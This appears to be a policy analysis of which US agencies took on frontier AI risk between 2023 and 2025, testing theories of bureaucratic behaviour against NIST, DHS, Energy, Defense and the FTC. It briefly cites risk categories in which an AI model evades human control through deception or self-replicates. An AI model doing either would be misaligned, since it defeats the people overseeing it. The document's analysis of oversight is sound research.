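# Which US agencies claimed frontier AI risk, 2023 to 2025, and why

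## What counts as a claim, and what the theories predict

Between 2023 and 2025 no statute made any US agency responsible for the dangers of the most capable AI models, but several agencies still had to decide how much responsibility to take for them. By the end of 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) housed an AI Safety Institute, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had an AI advisory board, the Energy Department had an office for emerging technologies, and the Defense Department had a central office for AI. Few of them had sought responsibility for the gravest risks, and much of their work on those risks began with an order from the White House. This reluctance needs explaining because political scientists have often described officials as eager for new work and the money that comes with it.

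A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Frontier risk means large-scale harm that such a model could enable or cause, through a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attack or the loss of human control over the system. For example, a model might guide someone with no laboratory training through making a pathogen. Narrower harms come from AI in particular uses. They include discrimination, such as a hiring program that marks down disabled applicants, as well as fraud, unsafe products and failures in one infrastructure sector. Some cases are close to the border between the two. Faulty control software at a power company is a narrower harm, but a general-purpose model that let a small group attack many power companies at once would be a frontier risk.

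NIST, part of the Commerce Department, develops measurement methods and technical standards and has almost no power to compel companies. DHS, which Congress created after the September 2001 attacks, covers borders and disasters, and its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps infrastructure operators. The Energy Department runs national laboratories, and its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The Defense Department buys and uses AI on a large scale, partly through its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), and includes the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity. The consumer and civil rights regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission, enforce older laws against fraud and discrimination and serve here as a contrast.

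### Claims and assignments

A claim is an agency's own effort to take on a problem, whereas an assignment is a task that the president or Congress gives it. Carrying out an assignment shows that an agency follows orders, but it reveals little about what the agency's leaders wanted.

Four kinds of evidence can show a claim: public statements, new offices, requests for money or legal authority, and work that an agency begins without an order. A public statement should count for less than the others because it takes little effort. Creating an office takes more, but the agency may have been ordered to do it, so it matters whether the office came before any order. A request for a statute commits the agency in front of Congress, and work without an order uses staff and money that its leaders could have spent elsewhere.

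Agency budget requests are hard to interpret because the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) makes the final decisions on them before Congress sees them. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis 2004) describes the rules as of 1996, when OMB cleared budget justifications and testimony in advance and told witnesses not to volunteer opinions at odds with the president's programme. A few regulators, such as the Consumer Product Safety Commission, have authority to bypass that review, but NIST, DHS, Energy and Defense do not. A figure in the president's budget therefore reflects both what the agency sought and what the White House allowed, and a missing figure may mean that OMB turned down a request.

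Asking officials directly has its own problems. For *Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall*, Marsh, Smith and Richards (2000) interviewed 77 senior British civil servants, retired and serving, about reforms they had lived through. They had to defend the method against economists who distrust it, such as Milton Friedman, who had compared asking businessmen to explain their decisions with asking octogenarians why they had lived so long. They replied that spending figures alone cannot show how officials saw their choices. That seems right, but officials talking to a committee or a reporter have reasons to sound willing.

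An assignment can also become a claim if the agency does more than its order requires, asks Congress to make the task permanent, or keeps working after a president withdraws the order. Its officials may also have lobbied for the order, in which case the claim is real but easy to miss. Signs of avoidance can include a missed deadline, unspent money or a public statement that the matter belongs to someone else. Silence is weaker evidence, since an agency's leaders may not have considered the question.

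### Theories of what officials want

The budget-maximizing theory comes from the economist William Niskanen. In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968), he listed what a senior official might want, including salary, power, public reputation and ease of managing the bureau, and contended that all of these rise with the bureau's total budget. The official therefore seeks the largest budget, provided that it covers the minimum cost of the work.

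The official has leverage because a bureau offers the legislature its whole output for a whole budget, take it or leave it, and so can absorb the surplus value that a buyer of single units would keep. In Niskanen's model, the value of one more unit falls as output Q grows (V = a − bQ) while its cost rises (C = c + 2dQ). The budget comes to aQ − bQ²/2 and the total cost to cQ + dQ². The bureau expands until the two are equal, at an output of 2(a − c)/(b + 2d), unless the value of a further unit reaches zero first, in which case it stops at a/b with a budget larger than its costs. In his worked example, a competitive industry produces 100 units and a bureau facing the same conditions produces about 167. He also expected officials to spend a good part of their time promoting demand, for instance by citing a public "need" or a military "requirement".

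For frontier AI, the theory predicts that any agency with a plausible connection to the problem will ask for money to work on it and stress its seriousness. The prediction fails if agencies pass up money within reach, or claim the work without seeking funds. Niskanen modified the model in important ways in 1975, according to *The Synergy of Practice and Theory*, a 2013 post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, but the 1968 version gives the sharper prediction. The main objection is that the legislature in the original model can do little except accept or refuse. Miller and Moe argued against Niskanen that growth depends on how legislators choose to oversee their bureaus. If so, an agency's modest AI budget may reflect Congress's choices rather than how much money the agency wanted.

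Patrick Dunleavy, a British political scientist, doubted that top officials care much about budgets. In his bureau-shaping theory, they seek interesting, high-status work close to the centre of power, and they will give up money to get it. In Marsh and colleagues' account of the theory, officials can pursue such work by reorganizing internally, changing working practices, redefining relations with outside partners, competing with other bureaus, and handing troublesome routine work to other bodies. Dunleavy thought this explained why British officials accepted cuts and the transfer of much of their departments' work to separate bodies.

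For frontier AI, the theory predicts that agency leaders will want to do research, advise ministers or presidents, and meet the heads of AI companies. It also predicts that they will not want to license, inspect or handle complaints, however large the budget. An agency whose leaders asked for inspection duties would be evidence against the theory.

The interviews in Whitehall weaken the theory. Some senior officials liked management, and many did not see a clear line between managing and making policy. Marsh and colleagues also concluded that politicians, rather than civil servants, had played the main part in creating the new bodies. The sample covered four departments and leaned towards the highest grades, but Dunleavy's argument is about those grades. In a later chapter, *The bureaucracy as an interest group*, Dunleavy allows that motives vary with the kind of agency. Some top officials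 may oversupply, as in defense, while others may cut budgets too far, as in welfare. This makes the theory more realistic and, for the Defense Department, harder to refute.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson put control ahead of size. Wilson (1989), in *Bureaucracy*, drew on armies, schools, prisons and regulators to argue that each agency develops a culture around its critical tasks. His autonomy theory holds that executives prize undisputed jurisdiction over those tasks, and will turn down growth that threatens it. He gave them practical rules:

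- Seek tasks that no other organization performs.
- Fight organizations that try to perform yours.
- Avoid tasks that differ greatly from the agency's central mission.
- Be wary of joint ventures.
- Avoid tasks that will divide the agency's constituency or make it hostile.
- Avoid repeating the kind of work that has already brought the agency trouble.

These rules conflict on frontier AI. In early 2023 no agency had the job of testing frontier models before release, which should have made it attractive. But the job also required help from other agencies and from the companies being tested, which should have put officials off. Testing the theory requires deciding which rule wins. Wilson's emphasis on undisputed control suggests that an agency will claim the part of the problem it can handle alone and leave the parts it would have to share. An agency that pressed to join a crowded joint effort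 it did not control would be evidence against him.

Wilson's warning about distant tasks resembles an older idea, which this report calls mission fit. Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon official, argued in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974) that the dominant group in an organization has a view of the organization's "essence", meaning what its missions and capabilities should be. Officials fight for work that belongs to the essence, are indifferent to work that does not, and sometimes try to push out a growing side function. In his account, senior Air Force officers cared much more about flying combat aircraft than about moving the Army's troops.

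Mission fit predicts that agencies will divide frontier risk according to their existing work, with nuclear questions going to the Department of Energy and attacks on infrastructure to DHS. Loss of human control over an AI system doesn't resemble any agency's existing work, so it should go unclaimed. The prediction fails if an agency claims that risk, or ignores one that closely resembles its existing work.

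Daniel Carpenter used reputation theory to explain the behavior of the Food and Drug Administration in *Reputation and Power* (2010). The theory is that officials take on work that strengthens their standing with the audiences they depend on, and avoid work that could damage it. These audiences include companies, scientists, members of Congress and the courts, each with beliefs about what the agency is for and how well it does it. A well-regarded test of a frontier AI model would display rare expertise, but an agency that declared a model safe shortly before a disaster might not recover for years. The theory therefore predicts that officials will prefer to publish test methods and avoid verdicts on whether models are safe.

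Carpenter and Niskanen disagree about whether an agency would turn down money to protect its reputation. Niskanen treated public reputation as something that grows with the budget, so an official never has to choose between them. If Carpenter is right, an agency will sometimes refuse a well-funded task because failure would be public. Such a refusal would be strong evidence for his theory, though refusals often happen in private.

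### Presidents and the design of agencies

All of these theories start from what people inside agencies want. Terry Moe, William Howell and David Lewis start instead from the White House, as does the view this account calls presidential direction, which holds that agencies' roles reflect the president's choices. As Lewis summarizes Moe's argument, a coalition in power fears losing the next election, so it protects its policies with detailed statutes, fixed terms for appointees and other barriers to later interference. What a president creates alone usually lacks these barriers.

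*Agencies by Presidential Design* (Howell and Lewis 2002) examined the 425 agencies that the *United States Government Manual* lists as new between 1946 and 1995. Presidents and their appointees created 245 of them without a new statute. The table gives the study's figures by route of creation. Presidents could issue reorganization plans, which took effect unless Congress acted against them, but they lost that power after a Supreme Court ruling in 1983.

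| Route of creation | Agencies | Average life (years) | In a cabinet department or the president's executive office | Fixed terms for appointees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation | 180 | 17.6 | 56% | 31% |
| Executive order | 43 | 8.8 | 67% | None |
| Order of a department or agency head | 172 | 12.1 | 84% | None |
| Reorganization plan | 30 | 18.6 | 47% | 10% |

The average lifespans don't account for the many agencies still running when the data ended, so they are useful only for comparison. Agencies that began without legislation were also smaller, and 58 per cent had their own line in the budget, against 71 per cent of those that Congress created. Presidents acted alone more often when members of Congress were further apart in their views. That fits the AI case, since Congress passed no general law on frontier models in these years. Congress can still withhold money, but a working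 agency can be awkward to close. President Kennedy created the Peace Corps by executive order, and it had 600 volunteers in eight countries by the time Congress took up a law for it.

Lewis then studied what makes agencies last, and found that 250 of the 423 agencies that began between 1946 and 1997, or 59 per cent, had ended by the close of 1997. His earlier paper, *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), put the share at 62 per cent. The median life was ten years. Other things equal, an agency based on a statute was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to survive fifteen years than one based on executive action, and 20 to 30 points more likely to survive fifty. Regulatory agencies had about a 48 per cent chance of reaching fifty years, and others about 25 per cent.

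Lewis's coefficients imply that an agency's yearly risk of termination rose by about 65 per cent when a party other than the one in power at its founding took the White House, and by about 60 per cent when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress. Both conditions held from January 2025 for the AI units founded under Biden, which together imply a risk about 2.6 times as high as if neither held. This estimate deserves limited weight because it comes from agencies of another era. Lewis also found that a statute did not give significantly more protection under Republican presidents, which is evidence against the objection that presidents who dislike government simply close whatever is easiest to close.

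His explanation for the pattern is less secure than the pattern itself. He argues that agencies with protection from the president produce policies closer to what the middle of Congress wants, so Congress leaves them alone. He assumes this link without demonstrating it, because he has no measure of policy across agencies.

In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) model politicians as ending an agency only after learning about it, so the risk of termination need not be highest at the start and fall steadily with age. Carpenter and Lewis also expect fewer terminations when deficits are high, because closing an agency costs money. Both points would favour the survival of an AI office about a year old in early 2025.

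These findings lead to different forecasts for different agencies. The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute without a statute of its own, which leaves it vulnerable. Lewis, in *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design*, treats the NNSA, by contrast, as an example of an agency insulated from political control. But an agency created without a statute can still last. Howell and Lewis count the NSA among those created by executive order, and it has outlived most of its contemporaries. The findings don't cover the DHS advisory board, because both datasets exclude advisory commissions.

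Libgober (2020) calls defining an agency's ending the main difficulty in the whole debate, and asks whether an agency has ceased to exist if its former staff do the same work under a new legal entity. Lewis left out agencies that were simply renamed or transferred. By his rule, the AI Safety Institute's change into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 would not be a termination if only the name changed. The rule does not cover whether the work stayed the same, and a test of presidential direction requires that information.

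### Predictions for four departments

The next table applies each theory to the four bodies. The entries are inferences from the theories, whose authors did not write about AI.

| Theory | NIST | DHS | Energy | Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget-maximizing | Asks for rising sums to test models and stresses the need | Asks for frontier-risk money for several of its components | Makes the largest bid, built on laboratories and computers | Asks for new money, though the sums hardly alter its total |
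| Bureau-shaping | Seeks research and advisory work; declines inspection even with funding | Leaders convene companies and advise; they leave routine checks to others | Leaders seek a part in national strategy and pass routine tests to contractors | Seeks large programmes as well as strategy work |
| Autonomy | Claims test methods that no other agency sets; guards them | Avoids a problem that it would share with many agencies | Claims nuclear tests and keeps them under its own control | Claims its own systems; avoids joint civilian testing |
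| Mission fit | Claims measurement; declines to rule on a model's release | Claims attacks on infrastructure; neglects loss of control | Claims nuclear questions and big science; neglects loss of control | Claims military uses and foreign threats; neglects civilian models |
| Reputation | Publishes neutral methods; avoids faulting companies in public | Claims visible help to infrastructure operators; avoids divisive tasks | Claims work that displays its laboratories' rare expertise | Claims work that shows military strength; avoids policing companies |
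| Presidential direction | Takes up and drops the work as the White House changes | Keeps its board only while the president wants one | Shifts its bids with White House priorities; the NNSA's core work continues | Changes its AI offices and tasks on orders from above |

In several cells, the theories predict nearly the same behaviour, so the record gives no basis for choosing between them. For example, mission fit, autonomy and reputation all predict Energy's interest in nuclear risk, and a request for money would also fit Niskanen's budget-maximizing theory. A joint programme could help separate them. If Energy's officials welcome shared testing with NIST on nuclear questions, that would support mission fit and count against autonomy. A bid for subjects far from nuclear weapons and laboratory science, along with a large funding request, would favour the budget-maximizing theory over both.

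Four of the theories predict that NIST will be reluctant to rule on whether a model is fit for release, because the work is routine and contentious, angers the companies NIST depends on, lies outside measurement, or risks a public failure. Reluctance would count against budget-maximizing if the duty came with money, but it does little to distinguish the other four. An offer of a prestigious task outside measurement science would be more informative, because bureau-shaping predicts that NIST's leaders would accept it and mission fit predicts that they would refuse.

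Budget-maximizing and bureau-shaping are both consistent with the Defense Department wanting large programmes, so ambitious spending there supports neither over the other. Neglect of civilian frontier models wouldn't help distinguish between autonomy, mission fit and reputation, since all three predict it. DHS is useful for comparing mission fit with autonomy. Mission fit predicts that it would claim the risk of attacks on infrastructure, which are close to its daily work, while autonomy predicts that it would hold back, because it shares that field with the agencies responsible for particular sectors such as energy and finance.

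When a president orders an agency to do what its leaders already wanted, presidential direction predicts the same behavior as the other theories. This is true of much of the record from October 2023, when the White House began assigning work to agencies. The clearest tests are therefore what agencies did about frontier models before they received any order, and what they kept doing after a new president withdrew the order.

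## Before October 2023: regulators claim the harms their statutes already covered

On 25 April 2023, six months before the White House assigned agencies work on frontier models, four regulators announced that existing law applied to AI. They were the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive and unfair business practices; the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises lenders; the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, which enforces laws against discrimination; and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces laws against discrimination at work.

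In *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*, Chopra, Clarke and colleagues described what each agency had already done under its own laws. The CFPB had told lenders that the complexity of their software was no defense for violating credit law. The Civil Rights Division had told a court that the Fair Housing Act covers algorithms that screen tenants, and the EEOC had explained how disability law applies to hiring software. The FTC had gone furthest, making firms destroy algorithms trained on data they should not have collected and warning that deploying AI before assessing and mitigating its risks might violate the FTC Act.

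Chopra and colleagues described risks of unlawful bias and harm to consumers, which they blamed on skewed data, systems too opaque to check, and designers who misjudge how people will use their products. They did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. They also did not ask Congress for money or new powers, and they noted that the document was not enforceable. A law firm wrote on JD Supra that the document covered no new ground and interpreted it as a "tacit acknowledgement" that Congress was unlikely to pass a comprehensive AI law soon.

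The statement is stronger evidence of a claim because there was casework behind it. Some of that work came before any White House prompting. The CFPB issued its circular in 2022, and President Biden told agencies in February 2023 to use their civil rights powers against algorithmic discrimination. FTC chair Lina Khan summarized the agencies' shared position in the FTC press release: "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books."

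### The FTC and OpenAI

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, had already tried to bring frontier risk to the FTC in March 2023, when it filed a complaint about GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The group quoted OpenAI's warnings about weapons proliferation and cybersecurity, and objected that no independent party had assessed the model before its release.

That July the *Washington Post* published a leaked FTC demand to OpenAI for documents and answers. Such demands can precede a lawsuit. Nothing public shows that the complaint prompted this one. The 20-page demand concerned possible breaches of consumer protection law, according to PBS's *ChatGPT company probed over consumer protection issues* (2023), and the FTC declined to comment. Lawyers who read the leaked copy found familiar concerns in it. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms* stressed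 the questions about advertising. ArentFox Schiff's *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View* listed questions about training data, false statements about real people, and a bug that had let some users see the titles of other users' chats.

The FTC came closer to frontier risk in one question, which asked for complaints about "safety challenges" that OpenAI's models had caused. The phrase came from the document in which OpenAI described GPT-4's dangers. As ArentFox Schiff pointed out, the challenges OpenAI listed included the spread of conventional and unconventional weapons and the discovery of software flaws to attack. But in mid-2023, customers were far more likely to have complained about invented facts than about help with a pathogen.

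ArentFox Schiff also thought such answers could lead to a lawsuit. Under the FTC's "means and instrumentalities" theory, a company can be liable for supplying a tool that others use to break the law, and the firm thought this might apply to a model that made data breaches easy.

Ted Cruz (2023), the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, challenged even the narrower inquiry, writing to Khan in September that Congress had never authorized the FTC to police AI. He argued that the FTC Act covers harm caused by a product's use, and that inspecting models for bias would be like regulating the design of cell phones to enforce the do-not-call registry. He also contended that the FTC needed reason to believe a company held evidence of a violation before sending it such a demand. His examples of overreach were "disinformation" and "harms of representation", which he regarded as protected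 speech. He neither objected to nor endorsed the items on weapons and cyberattacks.

By the end of 2025 the FTC had announced no case against OpenAI from the inquiry.

### Scams, chatbots and medical devices

The cases the FTC did bring were smaller. In September 2024 the FTC (2024) announced five, against businesses that had used AI hype or sold AI tools that could be used deceptively. One of them, DoNotPay, had advertised a chatbot as a substitute for a lawyer. In a settlement described in the FTC's *Operation AI Comply* (2024), the company agreed to pay $193,000 and notify some subscribers. EPIC's *FTC Takes Action Against Businesses Using Unproven, Deceptive, and Fraudulent AI Systems* (2024) reports that the commission also faulted DoNotPay for failing to test the chatbot. So the FTC did address testing when a company had promised customers a result.

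Three of the other cases involved schemes that promised buyers an income from online shops, and the FTC continued these cases after the change of president. *FTC Cracks Down on Deceptive AI Claims and Schemes* (Werner, 2024), a company blog post that was later updated, reports that in 2025 the FTC won permanent bans on two of the operators and shut down the third.

The fifth case, against a writing tool called Rytr, ended differently. The FTC alleged that Rytr could produce detailed false reviews for its users to post, relying on the same "means and instrumentalities" theory. Two Republican commissioners dissented. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, became chair in January 2025, and that December the commission set the Rytr order aside, citing the Trump administration's AI policy. In doing so, the FTC retreated from the legal theory best suited to a developer whose model helps someone else do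 harm.

Under Ferguson, the FTC still questioned AI companies. In September 2025 it ordered seven firms, including OpenAI and Meta, to report on their companion chatbots and explain, among other things, how they looked for negative effects before and after release. The FTC was asking a frontier developer about pre-deployment testing, but it was mainly concerned with the chatbots' effects on children and teenagers.

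The civil rights agencies retreated further, although their statutes had not changed. The EEOC took its AI guidance off its website in January 2025, and in April President Trump told agencies to stop giving priority to cases based on disparate impact, meaning rules that disadvantage a group without any intent to discriminate. Many complaints about hiring software allege disparate impact.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a power over medical devices that no agency had over frontier models. Most devices above the lowest risk class, including software, need its clearance or approval before sale. In April 2023 it published draft guidance on how manufacturers could get advance approval for planned updates to devices that use machine learning, under authority Congress had granted four months earlier. It issued the final version in December 2024. But FDA review depends on a product's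 intended medical use, so a general-purpose model does not become a medical device just because it can explain a disease and how to spread it.

### What the FTC's chair said about extreme risk

Khan thought extreme risk from AI was real, but she didn't present preventing a catastrophe as the FTC's job. In a *New York Times* podcast late in 2023, she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 15 per cent, which she considered optimistic. When she spoke at Stanford on 2 November 2023, days after the White House issued its order on AI, she spoke about competition. SIEPR's *FTC's Lina Khan warns Big Tech over AI* reports that she saw signs of concentration in the AI market and that the FTC was examining the large technology companies' role in supplying key tools to it.

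EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows, too, was describing her agency's existing mission when she promised, in the CFPB release on the joint statement, to keep AI from becoming "a high-tech pathway to discrimination".

### Voluntary guidance and voluntary promises

NIST's main contribution before October 2023 was an assignment. In a law of 2020 Congress directed it to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, and NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is for any organization and any use of AI, from a bank's credit model to a factory robot. NIST sorted the work into four functions:

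- **Govern:** set policies and decide who answers for the system.
- **Map:** work out the context, and who could be harmed.
- **Measure:** test and track the risks.
- **Manage:** decide which risks to treat, and act on them.

Organizations can adopt all, part or none of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. In it, NIST advised that where catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop safely until the organization can manage them. But NIST gave no method for determining whether a model posed such a risk, which a measurement agency might have been expected to supply. In the summer of 2023, NIST convened a public working group on generative AI, with pre-deployment testing among its topics. This was the closest NIST came to claiming responsibility for frontier models before the White House gave it the task.

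The frontier risks did appear together, in some detail, in seven companies' promises to President Biden on 21 July 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to test new models before release, internally and with outside experts, for biological, chemical and radiological dangers, cyber capabilities, and the ability to copy themselves. The companies also promised to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. Eight more companies joined in September.

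No agency was responsible for checking whether companies kept the promises the White House had negotiated. The companies intended those promises to last until regulation on the same issues took effect. In principle, the FTC might have treated a broken public promise as deception, as it does when a company violates its own privacy policy. That would have let it punish a company for skipping a promised test, but not for releasing a dangerous model after running the test honestly.

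### The study the State Department paid for

Some departments had also set up AI units by then, such as the Department of Homeland Security's AI Task Force and the Defense Department's Task Force Lima, but these dealt mainly with their departments' existing work. The State Department's nonproliferation bureau, which tries to stop the spread of weapons, went further and hired Gladstone AI, a four-person company, to study the dangers of advanced AI. TIME reports that the department commissioned the work in November 2022 for $250,000. VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines* puts the start in October, before the release of ChatGPT. Either date is nearly a year before the White House order.

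The company interviewed more than 200 people, including laboratory executives and national security officials. In *Defense in Depth*, Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) treated the use of AI as a weapon and the loss of human control over it as national security dangers. They proposed a sequence of steps, which Claims Journal's *Government Commissioned Report* (2024) reproduces. The government would first impose interim safeguards, including export controls on the supply chain for advanced AI, and use the time gained to build up its own expertise. Congress would then create an AI regulatory agency, and the United States would seek to extend the same rules abroad.

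Harris and colleagues weighed their proposals partly by "breakout" time, an idea from nuclear arms control. Here it means how long an actor starting from scratch would need to train a system equal to the best in existence. Chip controls lengthen that time, but publishing a model's weights makes it almost irrelevant because anyone can then download the model. This explains the harshest proposals. TIME reported that under the plan, Congress would ban training above a set amount of computing power, and officials would urgently consider outlawing the release of powerful models' weights, possibly with jail terms for violations.

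The company released the plan on 11 March 2024, according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*. A notice on its first page said that the views were the authors' own and not those of the State Department or the US government. A department spokesperson confirmed to CNN that the department had commissioned the plan, and repeated that it did not represent the government's views. Such notices are routine on contract research, so this one doesn't prove that officials disliked the plan. But the department also appears never to have endorsed the recommendations or asked Congress to act on them, which is better evidence. It had little to gain from them, because the plan gave the main powers to a new agency, and the Commerce Department already ran most of the relevant export controls.

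### Legal limits or lack of interest

No reading of employment, housing or credit law gives three of the four regulators in the joint statement (the EEOC, the Civil Rights Division and the CFPB) power over a model that helps someone make a weapon, so we can infer little from their silence about what they wanted.

The FTC's power over unfair practices covers substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. This fits a customer cheated by a fake lawyer much better than a stranger infected by a pathogen, and Cruz's letter showed how quickly a senator would contest a broader reading. But the FTC had itself warned that deploying AI without assessing its risks might be illegal. It can also order companies to submit reports without alleging wrongdoing, and it used that power to examine investments in OpenAI and Anthropic in January 2024 and companion chatbots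 in 2025. It could have issued a similar order about tests for dangerous capabilities without a new statute, yet it is not known to have opened an inquiry into the laboratories' safety practices until 2026. Limited authority explains why the FTC did not regulate frontier models, but it seems to have left them unstudied because it was more interested in other subjects.

Mission fit best explains the FTC's choice, since fraud, competition and the protection of children are the agency's traditional work. Reputation theory explains it nearly as well, because suing sellers of dubious business schemes offends almost nobody, and the agency later abandoned the one case that split the commissioners. Budget-maximizing theory explains it poorly. The chair saw a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, which gave her a strong argument for a larger budget, but she is not known to have used it.

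Mission fit only partly explains the State Department's contract. It predicts that a nonproliferation bureau would study AI as a weapon, but not that it would pay for work on loss of control. Bureau-shaping theory may explain the contract better, because officials got to consider an interesting strategic question without taking on inspections or licensing. Still, $250,000 is very little for a federal department, and a single contract may reflect the curiosity of a few officials more than the wishes of the department's leaders.

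## The White House assigns the work in October 2023 and October 2024

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave NIST and the Energy, Homeland Security and Defense departments specific tasks on frontier risk. An executive order can direct the executive branch, but it cannot appropriate money or give an agency powers that Congress has withheld. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), also covers visas, hiring and civil rights. Most of the work on frontier risk is in section 4.

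The order did not bind the main consumer regulators, the FTC and the CFPB, because its definition of "agency" leaves out independent regulatory agencies. In the fourth section, Biden only encouraged such agencies to help assess risks in their sectors and to consider making safety guidance compulsory. The FTC's lack of interest in frontier models after October 2023 therefore did not violate the order. For the departments he did control, Biden created a White House AI Council of 28 named officials, chaired by his deputy chief of staff for policy. One of its jobs was to see that agencies finished their tasks on time.

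### Defining a dangerous model

The order introduced a category called the "dual-use foundation model", which overlaps heavily with the idea of a frontier model. A model belongs to it if it meets all of these conditions:

- It learned from broad data, generally through self-supervision, which means predicting parts of its own training data.
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters, or weights.
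- People can apply it in a wide range of contexts.
- It performs well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety.

Three examples illustrate the last condition. A model might substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically. The third is "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". A model with any of these abilities counts even if its developer added safeguards to stop people from using them.

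This definition is hard to apply because a model must be tested to find out whether it meets the last condition. The drafters therefore based the reporting duty on computing power instead. Until Commerce set better conditions, developers had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual arithmetic steps), or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners also had to report computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days and 10^23 in about 17 minutes, although real training runs take longer because they fall short of the theoretical maximum.

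No agency had orders to measure a model's ability to evade human control. Energy's list of threats to test for included nuclear, biological and chemical dangers but not loss of control. DHS had to report only on weapons. NIST had to write guidelines for managing the safety of dual-use foundation models, which covered the subject by implication, but its instructions named only cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples of harmful capabilities to evaluate. Commerce came closest to having an explicit task, because it had to make companies disclose any tests of a model's potential for "self-replication or propagation". Seven companies had promised in July to run tests of that kind.

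Mission fit predicts this gap. The drafters divided up the dangers that government agencies were already responsible for and left loss of control mostly to the companies.

### Tasks, deadlines and legal bases

The table lists the order's main tasks on frontier risk and related security questions. The dates follow from the number of days the order allowed.

| Agency | Task | Deadline | Statute named for the task |
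|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Guidelines for developers' own tests; benchmarks for harmful capabilities | 26 July 2024 | None |
| Commerce | Reports from developers of the largest models and owners of large clusters | 28 January 2024 | Defense Production Act |
| Commerce | Proposed rules on foreign customers of US cloud computing companies | 28 January and 27 April 2024 | International Emergency Economic Powers Act |
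| Commerce | Report to the president on models whose weights are widely available | 26 July 2024 | None |
| Energy | Plan for model evaluation tools and testbeds | 26 July 2024 | None |
| DHS | AI Safety and Security Board | None | Homeland Security Act of 2002 |
| DHS | Report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 27 April 2024 | None |
| Defense | Contract with the National Academies for a biosecurity study | 27 February 2024 | None |
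| Defense and DHS | Pilot projects that use AI to find and fix flaws in government software | 27 April 2024 | None |

Only Commerce had tasks that involved compelling companies. There were two, and the drafters cited a statute for each. For the other tasks, Biden relied on his general authority over the executive branch and each agency's existing powers. The agencies could write guidance, build tools and commission studies, but could not make a developer hand over a model.

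Biden told NIST to produce guidelines that would enable developers to conduct red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its flaws. He did not tell NIST to test models itself, although the later history of its AI Safety Institute suggests otherwise. NIST also had to extend two of its existing publications, one on AI risk and one on secure software, to cover generative AI. This work resembled the voluntary guidance it had been writing for years. NIST met the deadline in July 2024, but only with draft guidelines on managing the misuse of dual-use foundation models. Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) calls the draft an initial step towards carrying out the task.

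The Department of Energy had the most direct instruction to evaluate models. Its tools had to cover nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, infrastructure and energy-security threats, and to assess both existing systems and near-term extrapolations of what AI could do. The department also had to develop guardrails to reduce these risks. But it had to use existing solutions where possible, and its plan depended on available appropriations, so a large programme would need money from Congress.

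Of the two main DHS tasks, only the weapons report dealt directly with frontier risk. The board was to advise on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, so its work would mostly cover narrower harms. For the report, DHS had to evaluate how AI might help someone make such weapons, consult AI laboratories and outside evaluators, and recommend to the president how to regulate or oversee the training, release and use of the models concerned. The order therefore gave DHS an opening to propose a regulatory role for itself.

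The Defense Department's tasks involved little testing of frontier models. The pilot project was about using AI to protect military networks. The National Academies, a private body that advises the government on science, would do the biosecurity study, which had to cover how AI could increase biological risks and how it could reduce them. Defense could also raise further questions about AI and synthetic biology.

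Biological risk alone involved NIST, Energy, DHS and Defense, and the White House science office had a related task on screening orders for synthetic DNA. The White House required the departments to consult one another but did not name a lead agency for testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

### The reporting rule that Commerce never finished

Commerce made its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responsible for the reporting requirement. BIS administers export controls and surveys companies that supply the military. It already held delegated authority under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that allows the president to collect information about industry's ability to support national defense. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it believed were developing or planning dual-use foundation models.

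In September 2024 BIS proposed to make the reports regular. The proposal appeared in the Federal Register as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), and the process would have worked as follows:

1. Every quarter, a company would tell BIS by email if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do so within six months.
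2. BIS would reply with questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer.
3. The company would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify one.
4. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

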